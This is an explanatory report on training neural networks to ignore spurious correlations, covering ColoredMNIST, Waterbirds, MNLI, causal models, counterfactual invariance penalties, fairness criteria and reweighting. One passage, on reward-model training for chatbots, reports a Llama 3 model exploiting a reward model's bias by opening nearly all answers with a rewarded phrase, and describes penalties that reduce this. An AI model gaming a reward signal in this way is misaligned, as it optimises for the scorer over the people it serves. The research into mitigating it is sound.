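# Training neural networks to ignore spurious correlations with counterfactual constraints, and testing whether what they learn is causal

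## Spurious correlations, causal models and auxiliary distributions

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a relation between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but can weaken, vanish or reverse in data from elsewhere. Neural networks readily use such relations. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists medical classifiers that relied on hospital identifiers or image quality when diagnosing pneumonia or dementia, image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag, and a model of sheet-metal quality that relied on production speed instead of the forces on the metal. Such a model can seem excellent until it is used in another hospital or factory.

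Some methods for reducing a network's reliance on spurious correlations use a second source of information about which features should matter, such as photographs with their backgrounds swapped or data from a second hospital. They constrain the network so that its predictions fit this source too. Many of these constraints are counterfactual. They require that the network would have given the same answer if the background, and nothing else, had been different. Understanding what such a constraint adds requires knowing what ordinary training optimises and what "if the background had been different" means.

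### What ordinary training rewards

Supervised training starts from examples, each an input x with its label y, and a loss ℓ that measures how badly a prediction misses. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, picks the network parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

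The procedure assumes that future examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they do, any feature that helps to predict the label is worth using. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. The network can reach a low training error by relying on the colour of the landscape, but it would then misclassify a cow on a beach.

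The animal's shape is here a *core feature*, because its relation to the label holds in every distribution under consideration. The colour of the landscape is a *spurious feature*, because it predicts the label in the training data but that relation can change or vanish in other distributions. The colour depends on the type of landscape, which is a *nuisance variable*, written Z. A nuisance variable is a recorded or imagined variable that should not influence the prediction.

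Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that someone classifying birds by habitat would treat the background as relevant and the bird as the distraction. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others arise only from how people collected the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on every picture of one class.

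### ColoredMNIST, worked through

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small dataset, ColoredMNIST, in which every relevant proportion is known in advance. They start from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the provisional label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the label 1. A random flip then changes the label in 25% of cases, so even a perfect reader of digits agrees with the final label only 75% of the time. Last, they colour each image red or green to match the final label, with a fixed rate of exceptions: 10% in one training environment, 20% in another and 90% in the test environment. (An *environment* is one of several data sources that share the core mechanism, here the link between digit and label, but differ in other respects.)

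| Rule | Training environment A | Training environment B | Both, in equal parts | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A network can combine the two features, but it still makes the fewest training errors by ignoring shape. In 10,000 training images, half from each environment, shape and colour on average both indicate the correct label in 6,375 and both indicate the wrong one in 375. They disagree in the remaining 3,250, where colour is right 2,125 times and shape 1,125 times. Following colour whenever they disagree therefore minimises errors, and this is the same as using colour alone. In the test environment, colour indicates the wrong label nine times in ten.

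Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, did the calculation for a version that reduces each image to two bits, shape and colour, with +1 and −1 as labels. Under squared loss, the ERM solution outputs about 0.89 when both bits indicate +1, and about −0.31 when shape indicates +1 and colour −1, so its sign follows colour when the two disagree. Its loss in the test environment is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the best predictor that uses shape alone and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

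These figures come from the exact distributions, so they describe what ERM would do with unlimited data from the two training environments. More images from the same sources would give more precise estimates of the 85% and the 75%, but colour would still predict the label better than shape. Data from a different source could change that. If a third of the training images came from an environment where colour matched the label 10% of the time, colour's overall agreement would drop to 60% and shape would be the better predictor.

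Trained networks score close to the calculated accuracies. The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test environment. It presumably exceeded 85% by memorising training images, since the label flips are random. A network given only greyscale copies, so that it could not use colour, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test environment. Later work, including *Fishr* (2021), keeps the dataset's percentages and treats 75% as the target score.

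### Waterbirds and MNLI

In ColoredMNIST, shape alone cannot give more than 75% accuracy, so colour carries extra information in training. In two benchmarks closer to practice, the core feature is in principle enough to predict the label.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports 184 that show a landbird on water. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so they contain enough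 of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

In MNLI, short for MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In an example from *Just Train Twice* (2021), "This information belongs to them" follows from a remark that all this is their information. Crowd workers produced the data, and negation words became correlated with contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues therefore mark each pair by whether its second sentence contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. According to the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, about 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without one. The smallest group, pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

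Average accuracy doesn't show how well a network does on such groups, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the groups defined by label and nuisance variable (four in Waterbirds, six in MNLI). The ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3% on average on Waterbirds, with groups weighted as in the training set, but 60.0% on the worst group. On MNLI they scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

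Yet on the training examples, those networks were at least 99.9% accurate even in the worst group. They had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. The failure therefore differs from the one in ColoredMNIST, where relying on colour gives a lower training loss. In Waterbirds, a network that recognised the bird properly would fit the training set just as well, and more data could well help. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* suggests that networks still so often rely on the background because it may be easier to learn than the bird, or less noisy.

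Both benchmarks allow only rough comparisons between methods. A group of 56 training images is a weak basis for ranking them, and some Waterbirds labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version of the dataset.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have been

In all three datasets, the builders changed how colour, background or wording is correlated with the label, or singled out the cases where the usual correlation does not hold. Structural causal models give a precise meaning to changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. In such a model, each variable has a *mechanism*, a function that produces it from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms stand for everything the model leaves out and are usually assumed to be independent of one another,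 which rules out hidden common causes.

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) works with a model of two lines:

$$X := U_X, \qquad Y := 3X + U_Y$$

Both noise terms follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign := marks a one-way assignment. X could be a dose and Y a patient's response, in arbitrary units.

*Observing* means learning a value without changing the system. A doctor who sees a response of 6.5 can infer that the dose was probably high, and its expected value rises from 0 to 1.95. *Intervening* means replacing a line of the model. If the doctor forces the response to 6.5 by some other means, the second line becomes Y := 6.5 and the first line is unchanged. The expected dose is still 0, because the forced response gives no information about the dose.

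A *counterfactual* question is about a particular case that has already happened. For example, if a patient had a response of 6.5 to a dose of 2, we can ask what the response would have been at a dose of 1. We first calculate the patient's noise from the observed dose and response, as 6.5 − 3 × 2 = 0.5. We then set the dose to 1, and finally run the model again with the same noise, which gives 3 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. An experimenter who gave a dose of 1 to a new patient would expect a response of 3, because that patient's noise is unknown.

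The two versions of the patient form a *counterfactual pair*, meaning they differ only in the dose and its effects. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* notes that some critics regard counterfactuals as unscientific because nobody can observe both versions. This is less of a problem for images and text. A programmer can recolour a digit and observe both versions, although a rewritten review is only a guess at what its author would have written.

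Causal models also explain why some relations still hold in a new place. Suppose that altitude determines temperature through the same physics in Austria and Switzerland, but the two countries have different mixes of altitudes. A rule that predicts temperature from altitude can then carry over from one country to the other, while a rule that predicts altitude from temperature may not, because it also depends on the mix of altitudes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* generalises this into a principle of independent mechanisms, under which changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. In ColoredMNIST, the environments share the mechanism that links digit and label but differ in the one that assigns colour, so the test environment is an intervention on the colour mechanism alone.

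Correlation alone does not reveal which mechanism produced it. Two genes can have the same correlation with a trait, one because it causes the trait and the other because it shares a cause with the trait. Only knocking out the first gene would change the trait. Similarly, a network can reach the same training accuracy by computing different functions of its input. The function a trained network computes is its *learned mechanism*.

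### Two causal directions

In some prediction tasks the input causes the label, and in others the label causes the input. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with text. Shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, so the text causes the votes. A film critic chooses a rating and then writes a review to match, so the rating causes the text. The nuisance variable might be sentiment for the product reviews and genre for the films. For example, a predicted film rating should not change because someone replaced "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in the review.

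A nuisance feature and a label can be associated without either causing the other, for instance because they share a hidden cause. People who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more willing to mark reviews as helpful. Product type would then link a review's tone to its helpful votes. Selection can also create an association. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then genre predicts rating within the dataset. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs variants of ColoredMNIST in which colour is an effect of the label, shares a source of noise with it, or correlates with it because of how the images were selected.

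The causal direction between input and label determines which conditional distribution stays stable. When the input causes the label, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, expect P(label | input) to stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. When the label causes the input, P(input | label) stays the same, and P(label | input) changes whenever the labels become more or less common. Suppose a phrase occurs in 40% of favourable film reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones. If half of all reviews are favourable, a review with the phrase is favourable 80% of the time. If only a fifth are favourable, this falls to 50%, even though the phrase is as common as before in each kind of review. For this reason, Veitch and colleagues restrict their guarantees to new distributions in which the labels are as common as in training.

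Much of the literature uses "causal feature" for what this report calls a core feature. The term is accurate for the product reviews, where clearly explaining how a shoe fits earns a review votes. It is less accurate for the film reviews. A rating predictor should use praise, but praise is an effect of the critic's opinion, and adding it to the text afterwards would not change that opinion.

Researchers disagree about the causal direction between a handwritten digit's image and its label. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the image as an effect of the writer's intention to write, for example, a 7. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) adds that the class "7" only summarizes the brain states that drive the hand, and does not itself drive it. In a dialogue at the end of *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one speaker argues that the image causes the label, because annotators look at pixels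 and produce labels. The disagreement is partly about whether "label" means the digit the writer intended or the one the annotator assigned.

ColoredMNIST can also be generated in either causal direction. Arjovsky and colleagues pick the digit and derive the label from it, while Kamath and colleagues draw the label first and derive both shape and colour from it. If the two digit classes are equally common, both procedures produce the same joint distribution of label, shape and colour, so no amount of such data could show which direction was used. Shape is the core feature in both cases.

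### Auxiliary distributions

If one training distribution cannot show which features are spurious, that information has to come from elsewhere. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider a chain in which a core feature causes the label and the label causes a spurious feature. Without further knowledge, they argue, nothing distinguishes the two features, and a network will rely on whichever is more predictive or easier to extract.

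An *auxiliary distribution* is any distribution other than the original training one that is used to constrain the learned function. It can be another environment, such as the second colouring rate in ColoredMNIST. It can be the original data reweighted, as in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022), where the weights make label and background independent. It can consist of edited examples, such as a review rewritten to reverse its verdict, or of matched pairs that should receive equal predictions, such as X-rays of one patient from two machines. For language models, it can consist of tied preferences, where two answers differ in an irrelevant respect and neither should be preferred, or of prompts with and without a misleading cue.

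All of these sources use a human judgement about what should not matter, but the judgement need not be detailed. An expert who can name the spurious feature can edit it directly. Someone who knows only that two microscopes should give the same diagnosis can image the same specimen with both, and Bai and colleagues count this as usable knowledge even when nobody can say how the two images differ.

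## Counterfactual invariance and the penalties that approximate it

A film site usually stores each film's genre, the nuisance variable Z, with its reviews. But it has no counterfactual pairs, such as a horror review and the same review rewritten for a romance. To work without such pairs, Veitch and colleagues defined what it means for a predictor to ignore Z, derived a statistical pattern that such a predictor must show in ordinary data, and penalised networks for departing from that pattern.

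### Invariance and the parts of the input

Write X(z) for the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, with probability one,

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

The condition applies to each example separately. If changing the genre raised the predicted rating for half the reviews and lowered it for the other half, the average could stay the same, but the predictor would not be invariant.

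At least when Z takes discrete values, the input contains a part $X_Z^{\perp}$ that Z does not affect, and f is invariant exactly when it depends on $X_Z^{\perp}$ alone. Veitch and colleagues divide the rest of the input by its relation to the label. In a film review, the word "tedious" reflects the critic's opinion whatever the genre, so it belongs to $X_Z^{\perp}$. "Vampire" reflects the genre and not the opinion, so it belongs to a second part, $X_Y^{\perp}$. "Terrifying" is praise in a review of a horror film and rare elsewhere, so it depends on both opinion and genre and belongs to a third part, $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. Real text does not divide this neatly by words. The parts are functions of the whole input, and nobody can simply give the network $X_Z^{\perp}$.

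### What invariance implies for ordinary data

The causal graph restricts how f(X) and Z can be related across many reviews, because two variables can correlate only if an open path connects them. Conditioning on a common cause, or on a variable in the middle of a chain, closes the path through it. Conditioning on a common effect, or selecting the data by it, opens a path that is otherwise closed.

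In film reviews, where the label causes the text, genre and rating may correlate through a hidden common cause or through selection. Either way, every path from $X_Z^{\perp}$ to Z passes through Y, and conditioning on Y closes it. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies

$$f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$$

which reads "f(X) is independent of Z given Y". Suppose f looks for a phrase that occurs in 40% of favourable and 10% of unfavourable reviews, in every genre. If 80% of the horror reviews and 40% of the romance reviews in the dataset are favourable, f finds the phrase in 34% of the horror reviews and 22% of the romance reviews. So the output of this invariant predictor does correlate with genre. The correlation disappears among favourable reviews, where the rate is 40% for both genres, and among unfavourable ones.

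When the label is helpful votes, the text causes the label, and product type is a hidden cause of both the votes and the review's tone, which is $Z$ here. The path from a clear explanation (part of $X_Z^{\perp}$) to tone runs through the votes, which are a common effect of the explanation and the product type. This path is closed unless we condition on the votes, so the signature is unconditional independence, $f(X) \perp Z$. Conditioning on the votes would create a correlation between explanation quality and tone. For example, if book buyers are cheerful and generous with votes, then among reviews with many votes, the badly explained ones are mostly book reviews and so tend to be cheerful.

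Selection changes the signature again. Suppose the shop keeps only reviews that are cheerful or helpful. Every gloomy review in the dataset is then helpful, so tone and clarity correlate. Conditioning on Y removes this correlation, because Y is now in the middle of the chain from clarity to selection. The result also assumes that the association between Y and Z is *purely spurious*, meaning that given Z and $X_Z^{\perp}$, the rest of the input carries no more information about Y. Otherwise Y is also a common effect of $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, and conditioning on it opens another path to Z.

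| Causal structure | Signature of an invariant predictor | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | f(X) independent of Z given Y | None; Y and Z may share a cause or affect selection |
| Input causes label, hidden common cause of Y and Z | f(X) independent of Z | No selection |
| Input causes label, selection on Y and Z | f(X) independent of Z given Y | No hidden common cause; purely spurious association |

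If the input causes the label and the data suffer from both a hidden common cause and selection, the theorem provides no signature.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) later derived these independences from a single rule. The output f(X) must be independent of Z given any valid adjustment set, meaning a set of variables one can control for to recover the causal effect of Z on f(X) from observational data. For film reviews, Y is such a set, and for helpful votes with a hidden common cause, the empty set is one. The rule extends to other causal graphs and does not require Z to be discrete.

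### The MMD penalty

To turn a signature into something a network can minimise, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If u and u′ are independent draws from P, and v and v′ from Q, then

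$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(u,u')] + \mathbb{E}[k(v,v')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

When P and Q are the same, two draws from different groups are on average as similar as two draws from the same group, so the terms cancel. With a Gaussian kernel, they cancel only when the distributions are identical, so the measure also detects differences in spread and shape.

For a binary Z, the *marginal* penalty compares the network's outputs between the two values of Z:

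$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z{=}0),\,P(f(X)\mid Z{=}1)\big)$$

The *conditional* penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds up the results:

$$\lambda \sum_{y} \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X)\mid Z{=}0,Y{=}y),\,P(f(X)\mid Z{=}1,Y{=}y)\big)$$

The number λ sets the tradeoff between lowering the ordinary loss and reducing the discrepancy. Training requires the value of Z for each example, but the trained network makes predictions without it.

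The two penalties are not interchangeable, as a small calculation shows. Let Y be a film's score and Z the length of its review, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.6. The critic's opinion shapes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. The network sees Z and a core feature C, which equals Y plus independent noise of variance 0.16. The best linear predictors are then:

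| Training | Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.80 C + 0.12 Z | 0.13 |
| Marginal independence enforced | 0.80 C − 0.48 Z | 0.49 |
| Conditional independence enforced | 0.86 C | 0.14 |

The core feature C correlates with length because the score does. A network whose outputs must be unrelated to length can therefore use C only if it also subtracts a multiple of the length. Here the wrong constraint makes the prediction four times as sensitive to length as ordinary training does, with the opposite sign. The network can otherwise satisfy the constraint only by ignoring both C and length.

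### The experiments of 2021

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by 2026 standards. Their experiments no longer show what language models can do, but they still directly test whether the penalty has to match the causal structure.

One test added an artificial nuisance to Amazon reviews. Common words received one of two meaningless endings, so "the" might become "thexxxxx", and the choice of ending correlated with the label. Exact counterfactual pairs are then easy to produce by swapping the endings and leaving everything else unchanged. In this data the label causes the text, and the penalty that matches this structure is the conditional one. With that penalty, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels. With the marginal penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty also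 reduced accuracy.

The endings are an easy case because they carry no meaning and affect nothing else in the review. On reviews with natural variation in wording, the matching penalty again made the network less sensitive to the nuisance, while the mismatched penalty could make it more sensitive than ordinary training would, as in the calculation above.

They also tested the networks on data in which Y and Z correlated more weakly than in training, or in the opposite direction. Ordinarily trained networks became less accurate as the correlation moved away from its training value. Networks trained with the matching penalty were the most robust to this change. In MNLI, the label causes the text, because crowd workers received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. On this dataset, the conditional penalty improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, but the marginal penalty did not.

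All this requires knowing the direction of causation, which is fairly clear for film ratings and helpful votes but much less clear for a dataset whose history nobody has documented.

### What an invariant predictor guarantees on new data

The robustness theorem of Veitch and colleagues covers new distributions that share the causal graph, mechanisms and label frequencies of the training distribution. The correlation between Y and Z can still change, because the hidden common cause may have a different distribution or the selection rule may differ. Under the theorem, if the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant predictor on the new one.

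When the label causes the input, this needs no further assumption. An invariant predictor's loss depends only on the joint distribution of Y and $X_Z^{\perp}$, which is the product of the label frequencies and the mechanism that produces $X_Z^{\perp}$ from the label. Neither has changed, so every invariant predictor has exactly the same loss in both domains.

When the input causes the label, the association must be purely spurious. If it comes from a hidden common cause U, the effects of the input and of U on the label must also add up, as in

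$$Y := g(X_Z^{\perp}) + h(U) + \text{noise}$$

If the effect of U is additive, a new distribution of U can only shift the average label by a constant, and requiring equal label frequencies rules out that shift. Otherwise, U could change how strongly a clear explanation affects votes, so the best way to use the explanation would differ between shops.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor need not have the lowest worst-case loss over the possible new distributions, so a predictor that uses Z may do better. Their counterexample relies on a feature equal to AND(Y, Z), which is present only if both variables are 1. The word "terrifying" would be such a feature if it occurred in all favourable horror reviews and nowhere else. A review containing it would then be favourable whatever the correlation between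 genre and rating. Yet an invariant predictor has to ignore the word, since rewriting the review for a romance would remove it.

Suppose half of all reviews are favourable and this word is the only clue. The best an invariant predictor can do is output 0.5 every time, which gives a squared loss of 0.25. A predictor that outputs 1 for reviews with the word and 0.5 for the others never does worse. If at least a fifth of the favourable reviews in every dataset are of horror films, this second predictor's loss never exceeds 0.225, so invariance reduces accuracy in every dataset. Someone might still want invariance for another reason, for instance because Z is a person's race, but not for robustness.

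When the association is purely spurious, there is no such feature to lose. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove a stronger result for cases where the association between Y and Z arose only from how people selected the training data. In these cases, the best invariant predictor in training is also the best predictor of any kind on data without that selection. If the selection depended on the label, the result also requires the label frequencies to be the same in the training data and the unselected data.

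### Why independence does not establish invariance

An invariant predictor must satisfy the independence condition, but a predictor that satisfies it need not be invariant. For example, a classifier could output "favourable" only for horror reviews with an even number of words and romance reviews with an odd number. If even and odd lengths are equally common in each genre at each rating, its output is independent of genre, with or without conditioning on the rating, yet changing only a review's genre always flips the prediction.

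Fawkes and Evans work out how much room this leaves in the simplest case, with a binary Z that affects a binary output. Each individual case follows one of four rules: always output 0, always output 1, copy Z, or reverse Z. The data show how often the output is 0 for each value of Z. If that share is the same number p for both values, the output is independent of Z, but the proportions of the four rules still contain one free number, λ (unrelated to the penalty's λ). The probability that changing Z would leave the output as it was is

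$$P(\hat{Y}(0)=\hat{Y}(1)) = 1 - 2p + 2\lambda, \qquad \max(0,\,2p-1) \le \lambda \le p$$

For p = 0.5, this can be anything from 0 to 1. They conclude that no set of independences bounds the degree of invariance. However, the output frequencies can bound it. For p = 0.9, the same formula implies that at least 80% of outputs would stay the same, because few outputs are 1 for either value of Z.

They also show that, for discrete variables, invariant models make up a vanishing fraction of the models that satisfy the independences. For almost all discrete causal models, a function is invariant only if Z affects none of its inputs. If Z affects every available input, only constant functions are invariant.

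This last result need not apply to recoloured digits, even though a change of colour can alter every pixel. "Almost all" refers to models whose probabilities are picked at random, and a model of recoloured digits isn't one of them. Fawkes and Evans give a similar exception, in which Z changes a number only by adding 2 and so doesn't affect whether it is odd or even. Recolouring a digit likewise doesn't change its shape. The result is more worrying for a person's record, where race or gender may have influenced every entry in ways that no simple function undoes.

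Independence does imply some weaker statements about averages over groups. *DISCO* (2025), which penalises conditional dependence with a different statistic, considers data in which the label causes the input. In this setting, if the prediction is independent of the nuisance variables given the label, then variables that the label affects and shared causes contribute nothing to the relationship between label and prediction. Individual predictions can still change when Z does, as long as the changes cancel out.

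### The link to fairness criteria

Fairness researchers had reached much the same definition earlier. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another protected group, such as another race or gender. This is counterfactual invariance with the protected attribute as Z. As Veitch and colleagues noted, the two signatures are also known fairness criteria. Independence of f(X) and Z is *demographic parity*, under which a bank approves loans at the same rate in each group. Independence given Y is *equalised odds*, under which the bank's approval rate is the same across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not.

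The causal graph therefore determines which of the two a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies. Anthis and Veitch go further and give settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group criterion. In one, a model predicts reoffending from records in which race affects whether the police report a crime but not whether someone commits it, and they equate counterfactual fairness with demographic parity. The equivalent criterion is equalised odds if the label and the protected attribute both influence who enters the dataset, and calibration if the predictors and the attribute do. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same chance of the outcome in each group.

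These equivalences would make counterfactual fairness easy to test, but they depend on two assumptions, which is why they don't contradict the negative results above. The association has to be purely spurious, and the causal structure has to be *faithful*, meaning that no two effects of Z cancel exactly. Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about nature, where exact cancellation would be a coincidence. It is much less plausible for a network trained to reduce a dependence penalty, because one way to reduce the penalty is to cancel one effect of Z with another, as the predictor 0.80 C − 0.48 Z does.

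*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) claimed an equivalence without such restrictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) refuted it with a counterexample that needs only two groups and one normally distributed score. The predictor outputs how many standard deviations a person's score is above their group's average. This output has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds. For a person with an output of 1.5, the counterfactual output in the other group depends on the correlation ρ between the person's actual score and the score they would have had there. If ρ = 1, the counterfactual output is also 1.5. If ρ = 0.5, it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.75 and standard deviation 0.87. No dataset or experiment can reveal ρ, because nobody belongs to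 both groups.

A modeller who writes X := Z + noise, with one noise term for both groups, implicitly sets ρ to 1. Demographic parity can then deliver counterfactual fairness, but that result depends mostly on the assumption that ρ is 1.

### Assumptions under which independence is enough

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, looked for conditions under which a conditional independence is sufficient for counterfactual invariance. They use a weaker definition of invariance, which requires only that the *distribution* of the prediction, among cases with the same observed variables W, be the same whatever value the nuisance is set to. They then require the prediction to be independent of the nuisance and of the other variables in W, given an adjustment set S. They also assume that each relevant mechanism is injective in its noise, meaning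 that for fixed causes, different noise values always produce different results. An observer can then recover the noise exactly, as in the example of the patient's dose and response, and this removes the freedom that Silva's ρ represents.

Exact conditional independence is a very restrictive requirement. A trained network's output is a fixed function of its inputs, which in the synthetic experiments of Quinzan and colleagues are the nuisance, the variables it affects, and the confounders in S. If the output is independent of the other inputs given S, it can only be a function of S. Exact independence therefore reduces to the simplest known method, which is to use only variables that the nuisance does not affect.

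In practice, they reduce dependence without eliminating it by adding a penalty called HSCIC, a kernel measure related to the MMD that also handles continuous variables. Because their synthetic data come from a known causal model, they can calculate how much predictions vary when only the nuisance changes. As the weight on the penalty grew, this variation fell towards zero and the prediction error rose. The same happened with images of simple shapes whose horizontal position was the nuisance.

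Nobody can calculate that variation on real data, so checking invariance can't be used to choose the penalty's weight. Quinzan and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand how much accuracy to give up, say five percentage points, and using the largest weight that keeps the drop within that limit. They also name the assumption of a known causal graph as a key limitation.

The penalty is also hard to estimate. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) used synthetic data to compare HSCIC with CIRCE, a kernel penalty that requires less computation. HSCIC became less effective as the number of dimensions grew and failed completely at 20 dimensions.

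### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested such penalties on text from two sources, such as clinical notes from different sites. The source is the nuisance variable. In training, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the main test the ratio was reversed. They extended the theorem of Veitch and colleagues to this setting and derived independence given Y as the training objective. But the methods meant to enforce invariance hardly helped. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 0.57 for ERM, 0.58 for an MMD penalty and 0.56 for CDANN, which trains the network against an adversary that tries to recover the source. Discarding examples until source and label were unrelated gave 0.65.

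The comparison was reasonably fair, since it tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset and repeated the best one five times. Its results don't contradict the theorem, which is about predictors that are actually invariant. Tan and colleagues report that texts from the two sources remained separated in the networks' internal representations, and that penalties such as MMD could not easily remove the gap.

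Researchers have also used the same penalty in training chatbots. Developers often train a *reward model* on human choices between pairs of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added MMD penalties to reward models so that scores would not depend on nuisances such as an answer's length. Where a nuisance took many values, they sorted answers into bins and compared every pair of bins.

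In one experiment, the sentence "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the rest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was then trained against each reward model, and 50 answers were drawn per test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the sentence for 92.67% of questions. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and the conditional penalty, which is applied separately to preferred and rejected answers, reduced it to 19.78%. The user in these prompts always suggested the correct answer, so the test measured a verbal habit, not agreement with mistakes.

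The way Wang and colleagues built their data suggests that this result doesn't count against the theory. They derived the marginal penalty from a causal graph in which the answer causes the preference. But they attached the sentence with a probability that depended on which answer was preferred, so in their data the label caused the nuisance. An answer's content then correlates with the sentence overall, but not among the preferred answers or among the rejected ones, so the conditional penalty is the one that fits.

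The other results are mixed. For sentiment in Yelp restaurant reviews, the conditional penalty reduced bias most and raised accuracy to at least 97%, from between 59% and 79%. In IMDB film reviews, it reduced bias but lowered accuracy. On reviews that mention music, for example, accuracy fell from 74% to 56% with the conditional penalty but reached 88% with the marginal penalty. The marginal penalty also gave the lowest overall score for demographic discrimination, 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional penalty and 0.121 with neither.

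Requiring identical output is too strict for open-ended answers, as Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, because two answers may differ in names, pronouns or phrasing and still give the same advice. They instead require the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone of the answers to have roughly the same distribution for both versions of a prompt, but only for prompts where the change should not matter. For example, a patient's sex is irrelevant to a question about booking an appointment but may be essential to one about symptoms. They therefore labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender according to whether a correct answer may depend on the difference, following a policy they had developed with domain experts.

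## Breaking the correlation by reweighting or editing the data

The penalties in the last section constrain the network without changing its training data. Tan and colleagues got better results by discarding examples until source and label were unrelated. If the nuisance variable doesn't predict the label in the training data, ordinary training does little to make the network rely on it. Reweighting also aims to remove the correlation but keeps every example, while editing adds new examples made by altering existing ones.

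### Reweighting with a recorded nuisance variable

Makar and colleagues assume that every training example comes with an auxiliary label, their term for a recorded value z of the nuisance variable. They multiply each example's loss by the weight

$$u(y,z) = \frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}$$

Each example's weight is how often its combination of label Y and nuisance Z would occur if the two were independent, divided by how often it does occur. Underrepresented combinations therefore count for more, and in the weighted data Z carries no information about Y.

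Suppose two labels are equally common and an image's colour agrees with its label 90% of the time. Each of the two agreeing combinations makes up 45% of the data but would make up 25% if colour and label were independent, so its images get a weight of 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. Each disagreeing combination makes up 5% of the data, so its images get a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5 and each counts nine times as much as an agreeing image.

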